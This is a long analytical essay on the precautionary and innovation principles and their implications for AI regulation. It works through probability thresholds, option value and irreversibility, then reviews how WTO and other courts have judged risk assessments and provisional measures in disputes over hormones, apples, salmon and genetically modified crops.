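There are more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle, and they imply very different thresholds. The best-known is in the Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under this definition, uncertainty does not justify delay, but only where the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are cost-effective. This is a weak principle because it rules out only a threshold of 100% certainty, which almost nobody defends openly. It leaves governments to weigh the costs and does not assign the burden of proof. The SPS Agreement's article on provisional measures also contains a limited form of precaution.

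A 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin produced a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Their statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones. It does not mention costs, and it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. It does not specify how much they have to prove.

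Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told the US Senate in 2002 that when an activity risks significant damage and scientists are uncertain about the risk, governments should prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this the super-strong principle and points out that, read literally, it requires more proof than criminal courts, which convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

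The rival innovation principle also has weaker and stronger versions. A European industry group has campaigned since 2013 for the EU to assess fully how its proposals would affect innovation. On a modest reading, this only asks officials to count the benefits that would be lost to a false alarm, and Kaivanto considers it compatible with the Rio principle. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who defends "permissionless innovation", offers a more demanding version. Kaivanto quotes him as saying that society should allow a new technology by default "unless a compelling case can be made" that it will bring serious harm.

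Castro and McLaughlin apply similar reasoning to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Kaivanto calls their position the mirror image of super-strong precaution. That seems a little unfair, because ITIF supports regulation where market forces and existing law will not be enough and the possible harm is more than minor. But it advises governments to wait for specific AI problems to occur.

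| Principle | Who has the burden of proof | Probability of a hazard that justifies a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Super-strong precaution (Blackwelder) | The developer, who must show that no damage will occur | Anything above zero |
| Strong precaution (Wingspread) | The developer, to no stated standard | Not stated, but probably low |
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Nobody in particular | Below 100%, depending on costs |
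| Weak innovation principle (European industry) | Nobody in particular | Depends on costs, including lost innovation |
| Permissionless innovation (Thierer) | Whoever wants the rule | High enough for a "compelling case" |

The burden of proof matters most when tests are weak, because then whoever bears it will usually lose. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites drug approval in the United States as an example of precaution, since a company must show that its drug is safe enough before selling it. This works because clinical trials can distinguish good drugs from bad ones fairly well. Without a comparable test, requiring AI developers to prove safety to the same standard would amount to a ban, and AI would in effect be permitted if regulators had to prove danger instead.

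### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A government can often wait and learn more, but the threshold formula assumes that it decides once, with the evidence it has. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness when people will learn later how much preserving it is worth. Because a society can develop preserved land later but cannot undo development, preservation has an additional value, which economists call option value, even for someone who currently expects development to be worth more.

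The same reasoning applies to releasing a model's weights. Suppose that release brings a benefit of 3 if the model is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 2%. The expected gain from releasing now is 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 100, or 0.94, so release looks worthwhile. But suppose the developer could find out for certain whether the model is harmful by waiting a year, which would reduce the benefit from 3 to 2. The expected gain from waiting is 0.98 × 2, or 1.96, about twice as much. If the developer learned nothing in that year, which is a real possibility with hazards that people discover only by using a technology, waiting would just lose a year of benefits.

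Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which people learn about the risks of a technology such as generative AI. They find that society should adopt it gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Rules can also be hard to reverse, as Bommasani and colleagues' history of the internet suggests, and this can be a reason to delay them. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit a year for ten years, and there is a 15% chance that the hazard is real. If it is real, the expected loss is 10 units for each year without the rule. After one year of study, the government will know whether the hazard is real.

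| Policy | Expected cost of the rule | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Adopt it now for all ten years | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 1.35 | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| Adopt it for a year, then decide | 2.35 | 0 | 2.35 |

A permanent rule is better than no rule, but much worse than waiting for the study. The best policy is a rule that lapses after a year unless the government renews it. This ranking assumes that the government learns something from the study. If it learned nothing, postponing the permanent rule for the year would save 1 in compliance costs but add 1.5 in expected harm. For a rare catastrophe, the learning has to come from tests and experiments that somebody carries out, rather than from another year without an incident. The ranking also assumes that the harm is spread over ten years. If it all came in the first year, waiting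 would add 15 in expected harm and be worse than the permanent rule.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that the prospect of better science does not always favour caution about a technology. They compare two societies that use the same possibly toxic substance, which accumulates the way carbon dioxide does. The societies differ only in that one expects to learn more about the damage. That society has a reason to delay cutting back until it knows whether it needs to, a strategy the economists call "learn then act". It also has a reason to cut back early, because it will adjust its use to what it learns, which makes its future exposure to the risk larger as seen from today.

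Gollier and colleagues prove that, in their model, the second reason outweighs the first only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people save when their future becomes less certain. For a standard type of preferences, the condition holds only for people who would accept a coin toss between doubling their consumption and halving it. Many people would refuse that bet, and for them the prospect of better science is a reason to do less now. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI, where the size of a disaster need not be proportional to past use. But it does mean that expecting to know more later is not enough to justify early action. Gollier and Treich conclude that irreversibility favours keeping options open, but that competing effects like these give the general advice to do so under uncertainty "a weak economic basis".

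### Can precaution justify itself?

Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids everything, including precaution. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones, but other patients die while they wait for drugs that work. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government considered tighter limits on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency said that the cost of such clean-ups had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic. If a regulator must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, it can neither adopt these rules nor reject them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the new and vivid ones.

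This argument against the Wingspread and Blackwelder principles is hard to answer, but it does not apply to the threshold formula, which includes the harm that a rule does. If the rule in the first example also caused an expected loss of 0.5, whether or not the hazard was real, its threshold would rise from 1% to 1.5%. The risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal, so a government can usually still choose between them. Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle as "unobjectionable and important", and suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence might support only more research.

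A different worry is that the formula justifies too many rules. The threshold is the cost of the rule divided by the loss it prevents, so anyone who can imagine a large enough loss can make the threshold as low as they like. A rule that costs $10 billion and prevents a loss of $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, has a threshold of 0.01%. If someone multiplies the loss by 1,000 to include future generations, the threshold falls to one in ten million. Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* explains that risk analysts call such cases "zero-infinity" dilemmas because the probability is close to zero and the damage close to infinite.

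Part of the reply is that if a bare possibility of extinction is enough to justify a rule, a bare possibility that the rule will prevent an invention that would save humanity is enough to reject it. Neither possibility should count for much until evidence, such as a known mechanism or a test result, makes it more probable than the other. The formula also counts only the loss that the rule prevents. If the hazard is real, a licensing law that would reduce the risk of a $100 trillion disaster by a thousandth prevents an expected loss of $100 billion. If the law costs $10 billion, its threshold is therefore 10%, not 0.01%.

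Kaivanto argues that whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on what is at stake, and so rejects the fixed cutoff that some people prefer. Sunstein points out that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves serious attention. But when the threshold is as low as one in ten million, the decision depends on whether the true probability is slightly above or below that, and nobody can tell, even setting aside doubts about whether AI risks have meaningful probabilities at all. In such cases a government would do better to choose rules that are also worth having at probabilities it can defend.

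Thierer, Castro and McLaughlin are most persuasive on the benefits that people lose. ITIF cites research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnutrition in African countries that delayed approving them. Such deaths don't lead to public inquiries because nobody can name the victims. ITIF notes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in 2005 that radio chips would turn US passports into "terrorist beacons". The chips went into the passports, and according to ITIF the feared tracking never happened.

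These losses belong in the table as part of the cost of a false alarm. If the rule in the first example has a compliance cost of 1 and also loses 4 in benefits, its threshold is 5% instead of 1%, and someone who starts from a probability of 0.1% needs evidence of about 53 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Leaving out lost benefits can therefore make a bad rule look good. The loss depends on the rule, since delaying a model by three months gives up three months of its benefits and banning it gives up all of them.

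ITIF goes further when it argues that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits". Most of a technology's benefits are also speculative before anyone has used it, so an analyst should weight both harms and benefits by their probabilities. ITIF observes that most inventions have turned out to be beneficial, which is a good reason to start with a low probability of harm, but not to ignore later evidence about a particular invention. Thierer's advice that "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later" suits passport chips, which a government can replace. ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". It therefore disagrees with people who want early rules for AI mostly about whether advanced AI resembles nuclear power or passport chips, a question that evidence can help answer.

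## When evidence is sufficient: risk assessment in WTO law

The threshold formula starts with the probability that a hazard is real, and opponents of a rule can always say that its authors invented that number. Governments have made similar accusations against each other under the SPS Agreement since 1995. WTO judges have had to decide when the evidence for a protective measure was sufficient, and they have done so without ever specifying how large the danger had to be.

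### What the treaty requires

Under the basic obligation in Article 2.2, a government may apply a measure only as far as necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It must base the measure on scientific principles and may not keep it "without sufficient scientific evidence", except under Article 5.7, which covers provisional measures. Article 5.1 more specifically requires the government to base the measure on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 5.2, the assessor must consider the available scientific evidence as well as other factors, including production methods, inspection and testing, the prevalence of pests, and local ecological conditions.

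In its first decision on the agreement, the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body held that Articles 2.2 and 5.1 "should constantly be read together". A government therefore normally shows that its evidence is sufficient by producing a risk assessment. Paragraph 4 of the treaty's Annex A defines the term in two ways, depending on what the government fears:

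| | Food safety | Pests and diseases |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must evaluate | The "potential for adverse effects" on human or animal health | The "likelihood of entry, establishment or spread" in its territory |
| Where the danger comes from | Additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed | A pest or disease that arrives from abroad |
| What else the assessment must cover | Nothing further | The biological and economic consequences, and the effect of the measures the government might apply |

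The Appellate Body took the ordinary meaning of "potential" from a dictionary and concluded that it refers to a possibility, which is less than a probability. At least in principle, a government therefore has to show less to justify a rule about a substance in food than one about a plant disease.

Neither definition sets an acceptable level of risk. Each government chooses its own level of protection, which can be stricter than international standards and even require zero risk. In the threshold formula, WTO judges examine the evidence for $p$ and leave $p^*$ largely to the government.

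### Hormones in beef

Many cattle farmers in the United States and Canada use hormones to make their animals grow faster. The EU, which trade law then called the European Communities, banned the practice and imports of beef from treated cattle. The dispute concerned six hormones, three natural and three synthetic. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had already adopted standards that allowed the use of five of them. Most of the studies the EU itself submitted had concluded that these five were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The United States and Canada won before a panel in 1997 and again on appeal in January 1998, although the Appellate Body agreed with the EU on many points of law.

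The WTO judges held that Article 5.1 covers only risks that somebody can ascertain. This excludes "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that always remains because scientists can never prove that a substance will not harm anybody. If that doubt counted as a risk, a government could ban whatever it liked. Blackwelder's version of precaution, which would stop an activity until science showed that it would cause no damage, plainly fails this test. The EU had also appealed to the precautionary principle. The judges declined to decide whether it was part of general international law, but held that it could not override Article 5.1. They added that panels should remember that responsible governments commonly act with prudence when the damage to health could be irreversible.

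The judges also refused to set a minimum size for a risk. Dr Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel, had estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases would be related to oestrogens from all outside sources, and one would come from eating meat from treated cattle. The panel dismissed the estimate as a "statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million" and said that it was not a "scientifically identified risk". On appeal, the EU objected that this amounted to demanding a number. The Appellate Body replied that if the panel had meant to require a minimum magnitude of risk, the treaty gave it no basis for doing so. A footnote to the WTO report even multiplies Lucier's rate by the EU's population of 371 million, which gives up to 371 people with cancer. (Lucier was talking about women only, so half that number would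 be closer.)

Lucier's estimate was still not enough to justify the ban. The judges discounted it because Lucier had not based it on research into hormone residues in meat, not because the number was small. They thought that one opinion without such research behind it could not outweigh several studies that had examined the residues and found them safe.

That distinction matters for rare harms. In a group of a million women, chance alone would make the number of breast cancers vary by about 300 either way, so nobody could detect one additional case by counting patients. If the judges had demanded a record of victims, no evidence could have met the standard, even if Lucier was right. They asked instead for research on the residues, which scientists can do on laboratory animals without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

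The EU relied on plenty of general research on hormones, including 1987 monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, and articles by individual scientists. The judges accepted that this work showed "a general risk of cancer". But the work, though relevant, was not specific enough, because it did not address the residues in meat from cattle that farmers had given hormones to promote growth.

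Governments usually follow mainstream scientific opinion, but the WTO judges said that a responsible government may also act on a divergent view from "qualified and respected sources", especially when a threat to life seems clear and imminent. Article 5.1 requires a "rational relationship" between the measure and the risk assessment, which means that the results must reasonably support the measure. The EU did not have to show that its officials had read the studies before they adopted the ban. A government can also rely on another country's assessment if the science supports the measure.

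The decision's treatment of misuse is probably its most useful part for other fields. The EU had argued that some farmers would give their cattle too much hormone and that inspectors would have trouble catching them. The panel refused to consider this because it regarded control problems as policy ("risk management"), not science. The Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point, holding that a risk assessment can cover dangers "in the real world where people live and work and die" as well as those in a laboratory. Studies that find a drug safe at the approved dose don't show whether it is safe at other doses.

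Again the EU won on the legal principle but had not assessed the risk. The only paper it submitted that discussed misuse systematically set out a theoretical framework and did not investigate what happened on farms or at borders. The judges called the paper, at best, the beginning of an assessment.

For the sixth hormone, a synthetic one called MGA, there was almost no evidence. The United States and Canada said the material they knew of was proprietary and confidential, and declined to submit it. The EU still lost on MGA because Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment and the EU did not have one. This is an awkward precedent for regulators who depend on data that companies keep confidential, as AI regulators often do.

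### From possible to probable

The disputes over pests and diseases were harder for importing countries to win. Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon to protect its fish from disease. In 1996 it finished a report on wild Pacific salmon and decided to keep the ban, and Canada brought a case. In the WTO's *Australia* (1998), the Appellate Body held that an assessor has to identify the diseases and their possible consequences, then evaluate how likely each disease is to arrive and spread and how that likelihood would change under the measures the government might apply. The panel had thought that "some" evaluation of likelihood was enough, but the Appellate Body disagreed and found Australia's report insufficient. The evaluation could be in words instead of numbers, but gaps in knowledge did not excuse leaving it out. Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import guidelines,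 which Canada also challenged. Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, sees the dispute as evidence that the SPS Agreement can protect human health effectively.

Five years later the Appellate Body examined Japan's rules on American apples. Fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, was first reported in New York State in 1793 and had reached New Zealand by 1919, Britain by 1957 and Egypt by 1964. Japan said it was still free of the disease and wanted to keep it out. The WTO's *Japan* (2003) lists ten requirements, all of which exporters had to meet. The apples had to come from designated orchards in Washington and Oregon that were free of fire blight, had a 500-metre buffer zone around them and were inspected at least three times a year. Packers had to disinfect the apples, the harvesting containers and the packing facility with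 chlorine.

Japan based all this on a 1999 risk analysis, which failed for several reasons. One was that it showed fire blight could enter Japan on apples but did not properly evaluate how probable this was. For an imported apple to start an outbreak, it has to be infected, the bacteria have to survive storage and transport, somebody has to throw the apple away near a suitable tree, and an insect or the rain has to carry the bacteria to an open flower. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four steps has a chance of 1 in 100. The chance that a given apple causes an outbreak is then 1 in 100 million, and a country that imported a million apples a year would expect one outbreak a century. If each step had a chance of 1 in 10 instead, the country would expect a hundred outbreaks a year. An assessor who writes only that the disease "could" enter has not distinguished between these two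 situations. The experts who advised the panel found that Japan's analysis had overlooked several of the steps.

Another reason was that Japan had assessed together all the plants that can carry fire blight. Some of these, such as nursery stock, are known to spread the disease, and both sides' evidence showed that the risk varied greatly between kinds of plant. Japan replied that how to organise an assessment was a matter of methodology. The WTO judges agreed that a government can organise its assessment by disease or by product, but said it has to give a likelihood for each pathway, in this case apple fruit. They explained that an abstract "risk of cancer" has no meaning under the treaty, unlike the risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes.

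Japan had also assessed only its existing measure. The definition refers to measures "which might be applied", so Japan should have considered alternatives, such as inspecting orchards without requiring a buffer zone, and asked whether all ten elements were necessary together. Two of the panel's experts thought that Japan had set out to show that each existing requirement did some good and had then concluded that it needed them all. The Appellate Body warned governments against tailoring assessments to justify decisions they have already made. This is slightly at odds with the hormone ruling, which allowed a government to defend a ban with studies that its officials might never have consulted. Presumably evidence can come after the decision as long as nobody designed it to reach a particular answer.

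### Who has to prove what

The complaining country must first present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win if the other side says nothing. Only then does the government that adopted the measure have to respond. In the hormones dispute, the panel put the burden on the EU from the start, partly because the ban was stricter than the Codex standards. The Appellate Body reversed this because the panel's approach would have penalised governments for choosing a higher level of protection. But the correction did not change the result because, according to a footnote in the WTO report, the United States and Canada had made their prima facie case.

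The burden of proof matters less here than in the debate over the precautionary principle, because the two sides argue about whether the importer's risk assessment gives good enough reasons for the measure. Neither side has to prove whether the beef is safe. An exporter can win by showing that the studies in the assessment are about something else, as the United States and Canada did, without settling whether the hormones cause cancer.

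### How closely judges examine the science

Panels usually consist of trade specialists, who cannot redo a toxicologist's work. But if they accepted whatever a government said, the treaty would have no effect. The hormone ruling required panels to avoid both extremes and make an "objective assessment of the facts", but gave little detail on how to do so.

The Appellate Body was clearer ten years later, in the WTO's *United States* (2008). After its defeat, the EU had commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee had written three opinions based on them. In 2003 the EU adopted a new law that banned one natural hormone, oestradiol, permanently and the other five provisionally. The United States and Canada did not think this was enough and kept their retaliatory tariffs, so this time the EU brought the complaint.

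The panel consulted six scientists, compared their answers and often followed the majority. The WTO judges said that the panel had taken over the risk assessor's job. They said it should have started with the EU's own assessment, identified the science behind it, and checked that this science came from a respected and qualified source and was rigorous enough to count as legitimate. Then it should have asked whether the EU's reasoning was objective and coherent, and whether the results supported a ban. The panel's experts could help with each of these questions, but it was irrelevant whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the EU.

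The EU believed that oestradiol damages DNA directly and that nobody could therefore establish a safe dose. Dr Boobis told the panel there was no good evidence of such damage in living animals, but Dr Guttenplan thought the evidence had become much stronger. Guttenplan called the evidence that harm actually occurs "weak", but thought the potential for harm "seems reasonable". His testimony may have been enough to support the EU, because the treaty's definition of risk assessment for food requires only an evaluation of the potential for harm. The Appellate Body criticised the panel for not explaining why it had discounted this testimony. It also found that the panel had treated the EU unfairly by consulting Boobis and another scientist who had worked on the international evaluations that the EU was disputing.

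The judges also slightly relaxed the demand for specific evidence. People's bodies produce oestrogens, and people also get them from eggs, plants and other food as well as from treated beef. The judges held that the EU had to connect the residues in treated beef with a possible harm, but did not have to separate their contribution from that of the other sources. The Appellate Body did not have the facts it needed to decide whether the new ban was lawful. In 2009 the EU and the United States made a deal that kept the ban and let more untreated beef into the EU.

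A government could read the 2008 decision as permission to do almost anything a respectable scientist would support. Australia read it more or less that way in a dispute with New Zealand, which had asked in 1999 to export apples there. Australia took until 2006 to finish its risk analysis, then allowed the apples in only under strict conditions, mostly because of fire blight. The analysis divided the route from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian tree into steps and gave each step a probability. Where the analysts thought the science was uncertain, they used their own expert judgement. Australia argued that judges should accept any such estimate within a range that scientists would consider legitimate.

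The Appellate Body rejected this in the WTO's *Australia* (2010). It held that judges should be lenient about which science a government relies on, as long as it is legitimate, but should examine the government's reasoning from that science much more closely. Expert judgement is part of that reasoning. A government may use it when evidence is limited, but must explain it. Australia's team had sometimes relied on it even where there was evidence. The panel had found that the estimates for four of the eight importation steps lacked sufficient support, including the assumption that the bacteria would always be present in the source orchards. This made any total that depended on those estimates doubtful too.

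The panel also found that flaws in Australia's method made the risk look larger. When Australia's team lacked the information to choose a most likely value, it took the midpoint of a range. For rare events, this can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose an analyst knows only that an apple's chance of carrying the disease to a tree is between zero and one in a million. The midpoint is 1 in 2 million, so the analyst would expect 100 million apples to carry the disease to a tree 50 times, although the true number could easily be zero. The WTO judges also pointed out that Australia's choice of a partly numerical method implied some confidence in the evidence. In 2011 Australia began to admit New Zealand apples under less strict conditions.

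### Antibiotics, benzene and corn

The EU's own courts apply a similar test to EU laws. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to speed up growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The manufacturer sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that a purely hypothetical risk, based on conjecture, could not justify a ban, but that the EU did not have to wait for scientists to fully demonstrate the danger. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, finding that the EU could depart from this advice because the EU had given scientific reasons of comparable quality.

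The US Supreme Court demanded more in the *Benzene* case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had reduced the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, and the agency assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe. The lead opinion held that under the agency's statute, it first had to show that workers probably faced a "significant" risk at the existing limit. In the opinion's examples, a one in a billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. Lucier's one in a million lies between these figures. The agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

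*Benzene* therefore requires a minimum size of risk, whereas the WTO's judges have refused to set one. A minimum protects companies from expensive rules against trivial dangers, but it can also delay good rules. In 1987, after estimating the risk, the agency adopted the same limit of 1 part per million that it had first tried to adopt nine years earlier.

Judges in regional trade disputes still use the WTO's approach. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified corn in tortillas and dough, and told its agencies to phase it out in other food and in animal feed. The United States complained under the USMCA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which has requirements for science and risk assessment similar to the WTO's. Mexico argued that Mexicans eat far more corn than other people, and in less processed forms, so assessments from other countries did not settle whether genetically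 modified corn was safe for them. It also wanted to protect its native varieties of corn.

The argument about diet was reasonable, and it resembles the EU's point that a risk depends on how people really live. But in its report of 20 December 2024, the panel found that Mexico, like the EU in 1998, had not based its measures on a proper risk assessment. It also found that the measures were not based on scientific principles, and it ruled for the United States on all seven claims. The panel did not dismiss Mexico's concerns about native corn, and suggested that Mexico pursue them through an appropriate risk assessment and talks with its partners. Mexico withdrew the measures in February 2025, and the next month it amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified corn.

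### Science and values

Some critics think these tests make judges look to science for answers it cannot give. The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel develops this criticism in *Science and Risk Regulation in International Law* (2010). The lawyer Robert Howse and the economist Henrik Horn raised similar concerns in a 2009 article on the WTO dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified crops. In their view, a government's decision about an uncertain danger also reflects what its citizens value and whom they trust, and a court hides this when it treats the decision as a scientific finding.

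Testimony from the second hormones case supports them. Dr Cogliano told the panel that nobody had demonstrated either the EU's view that oestradiol had no identifiable safe dose or the North American view that it had one. The two views were "different assumptions that each party uses in their interpretation of the available evidence". When the data do not show which assumption is right, the choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse, and a toxicologist has no special authority on that question. By following most of its experts, the panel had in effect made that choice in the EU's place. In 2008 the Appellate Body let the government choose, provided that respectable science supports its assumption. This answers much of the criticism, but judges still decide whose science is respectable, and a country cannot satisfy Article 5.1 with objections to a technology that are unrelated to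 health.

Defenders of the tests reply that without them, any government could protect its farmers by naming a danger that nobody can rule out. The salmon case supports this. Australia banned Canadian salmon but admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which the judges found were at least as likely to bring in disease. A country that only wanted to protect its fish would hardly have done that. Without a requirement to assess the risks, Canada would have found it much harder to expose the inconsistency.

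But a government can fail these tests even when its rule is sincere. In the first hormones case, the Appellate Body overturned the panel's finding that the EU's ban was a disguised restriction on trade. It accepted that Europeans were really anxious about hormones, and the ban applied to European farmers too. The EU still lost because it had not done the research. That result would be a mistake if the science requirement existed only to detect protectionism. The requirement makes more sense as a duty to investigate, which a sincere government can also fail to meet.

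A government that loses a WTO dispute can also keep its rule and accept retaliatory tariffs. The EU never lifted its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. From 1999 the United States imposed tariffs of 100% on about $117 million a year of European goods, and Canada retaliated on a smaller scale. European consumers kept the rule they wanted, and European exporters, including the makers of Roquefort cheese, bore part of the cost.

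## When evidence is insufficient: provisional measures in WTO law

The EU relied on Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement for its provisional ban on five hormones in 2003. The article lets a government protect health while there is still too little evidence for the risk assessment that Article 5.1 normally requires, as long as the government keeps investigating. Governments worried about AI have a similar problem, and the article offers a model for adopting temporary rules before there is proof of harm.

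Prévost (2005), in *What Role for the Precautionary Principle in WTO Law after Japan-Apples?*, gives the example of officials who find insects in a harbour just as a shipment of fruit arrives. They quarantine the cargo at once and inspect samples afterwards. Governments have long done this, and the negotiators of the SPS Agreement wanted to keep it legal.

### Four requirements and the codling moth

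Article 5.7 applies only where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". A government must base its measure on the available pertinent information, for instance from international organisations or other countries' rules. While the measure is in force, the government must seek the additional information it needs for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". WTO judges held in 1999 that a measure must meet all four requirements to be consistent with the article.

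That case was about the codling moth, whose caterpillars burrow into apples and other fruit. To keep the moth out, Japan banned eight American crops that could carry it, including apples, cherries, peaches and walnuts. An exporting country could get the ban on a crop lifted by proving that some treatment protected Japan equally well. In practice, exporters fumigated the fruit with methyl bromide, sometimes combined with cold storage. But under Japanese guidelines from 1987, an exporter who had shown that the treatment worked on one variety of a crop had to run more tests before selling another variety.

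The United States argued that nothing suggested variety made a difference. Japan pointed to test results that differed between varieties, but the panel found no evidence that variety caused the differences. The evidence therefore did not support the rule, and Japan fell back on Article 5.7.

Japan lost on that article too, because it had not done the research. It said it was learning from experience as successive varieties arrived without trouble. The Appellate Body held that a government does not have to use a particular method or obtain a particular result, but that the information it seeks has to be relevant to the risk. Japan's information did not address whether a fruit's variety changed how well the treatment worked. Safe shipments of tested fruit do not show what would have happened without the extra tests.

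Japan had also taken too long to review the rule. The law behind it dated from 1950, and the United States argued that a 48-year-old measure could hardly be called provisional. The judges counted only from January 1995, when the duty to review began, but they still found four years too long because the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. They held that a reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the information is to get, so four years might be acceptable where the information is harder to obtain.

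### Insufficient evidence and uncertainty

The codling moth ruling left open what "insufficient" means, because Japan had already failed the tests on research and review. The Appellate Body answered that question in 2003, in the dispute over fire blight and American apples. Japan argued that its ten requirements were provisional measures if the evidence was not sufficient to justify them.

Japan could lose under both articles because the treaty uses "sufficient" in two senses. Article 2.2 requires evidence sufficient to support the measure, while Article 5.7 allows provisional measures only when all the evidence, for and against, is insufficient to assess the risk. If twenty good studies find that a product poses a negligible danger, they make an assessment possible but do not support a ban, so a government that bans the product anyway fails under both articles.

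The WTO's Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow "an adequate assessment of risks", whether in numbers or in words. Scientists and growers had about 200 years of experience with fire blight, and the panel had found a large body of good research that described the risk from apple fruit as negligible. Japan argued that the article should cover both "new uncertainty", which arises when somebody identifies a new risk, and "unresolved uncertainty", which remains after a great deal of research. It considered fire blight a case of unresolved uncertainty. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the treaty refers to insufficient evidence and not to uncertainty, and the two concepts are "not interchangeable". But it added that the article can apply even after a lot of research, if that research has not produced reliable results.

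Suppose inspectors test 30,000 apples and find no bacteria in any of them. By the rule of three, up to 1 apple in 10,000 could still be infected, but an assessor can work with that uncertainty. If the laboratory's test misses an unknown share of infected apples, however, the assessor can't estimate an upper limit from the same 30,000 results, and testing another 30,000 in the same way would not help.

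If nobody has studied a new food additive and there is no sign that it is dangerous, a government may not restrict it even provisionally, as the WTO judges explained in the second hormones case in 2008. The article requires "some evidentiary basis" for thinking that a risk may exist. Evidence that a chemically similar substance caused tumours in rats would probably be enough for the government to ban the additive while having it tested. The judges did not say how strong the initial evidence has to be, but they required a rational relationship between the information and the measure, and said they would make allowances for a government in an emergency.

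If half of forty studies of the additive find harm, the scientists' disagreement does not make the evidence insufficient. The government can write a risk assessment, rely on a respectable minority view and adopt an ordinary measure, which carries no duty to do more research. But if a respected scientist argues that the studies cannot support any conclusion, for example because all forty used the same faulty method to measure people's exposure, the government may act provisionally on the basis of that view.

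A country cannot rely on Article 5.7 when there are many good studies, all of them reassuring, but scientists still can't rule out harm completely. Japan was in this position. The experts who advised the panel could not exclude a slight risk, and according to Prévost they were not comfortable with Japan dropping all its precautions, but the measure still failed. Japan then relaxed only three of its requirements and lost again before a second panel. After that, it dropped every requirement that did not help ensure the apples were mature and free of symptoms.

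This is a sensible place to draw the line if a provisional rule is meant to last until somebody learns more. After two centuries of study, another year of research is unlikely to remove the remaining doubt, so a provisional rule based on that doubt would never end. But the threshold formula depends only on how probable the hazard is, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 justifies the same rule whether it comes from excellent studies or from guesswork. In principle, WTO law deals with a small, well-measured risk under Article 5.1, which sets no minimum size. In the apples case, however, the panel found that Japan's measure was "clearly disproportionate" to a negligible risk, and the Appellate Body accepted this reasoning. At least for burdensome rules, that comes close to setting the minimum that the Appellate Body had refused to set in the first hormones case.

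### When somebody has already assessed the risk

A harder situation arises when a risk assessment exists but a government does not trust it. A WTO panel considered this in 2006, in the dispute over genetically modified crops. The EU had approved several kinds of maize and oilseed rape after its scientific committees found no evidence that they would do harm. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg nevertheless had a total of nine bans on these crops. The EU defended the bans as provisional measures and lost on all nine. The panel reasoned that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment because the EU's own committees had assessed the crops. The bans therefore needed a risk assessment to support them, but the committees' assessments supported approval.

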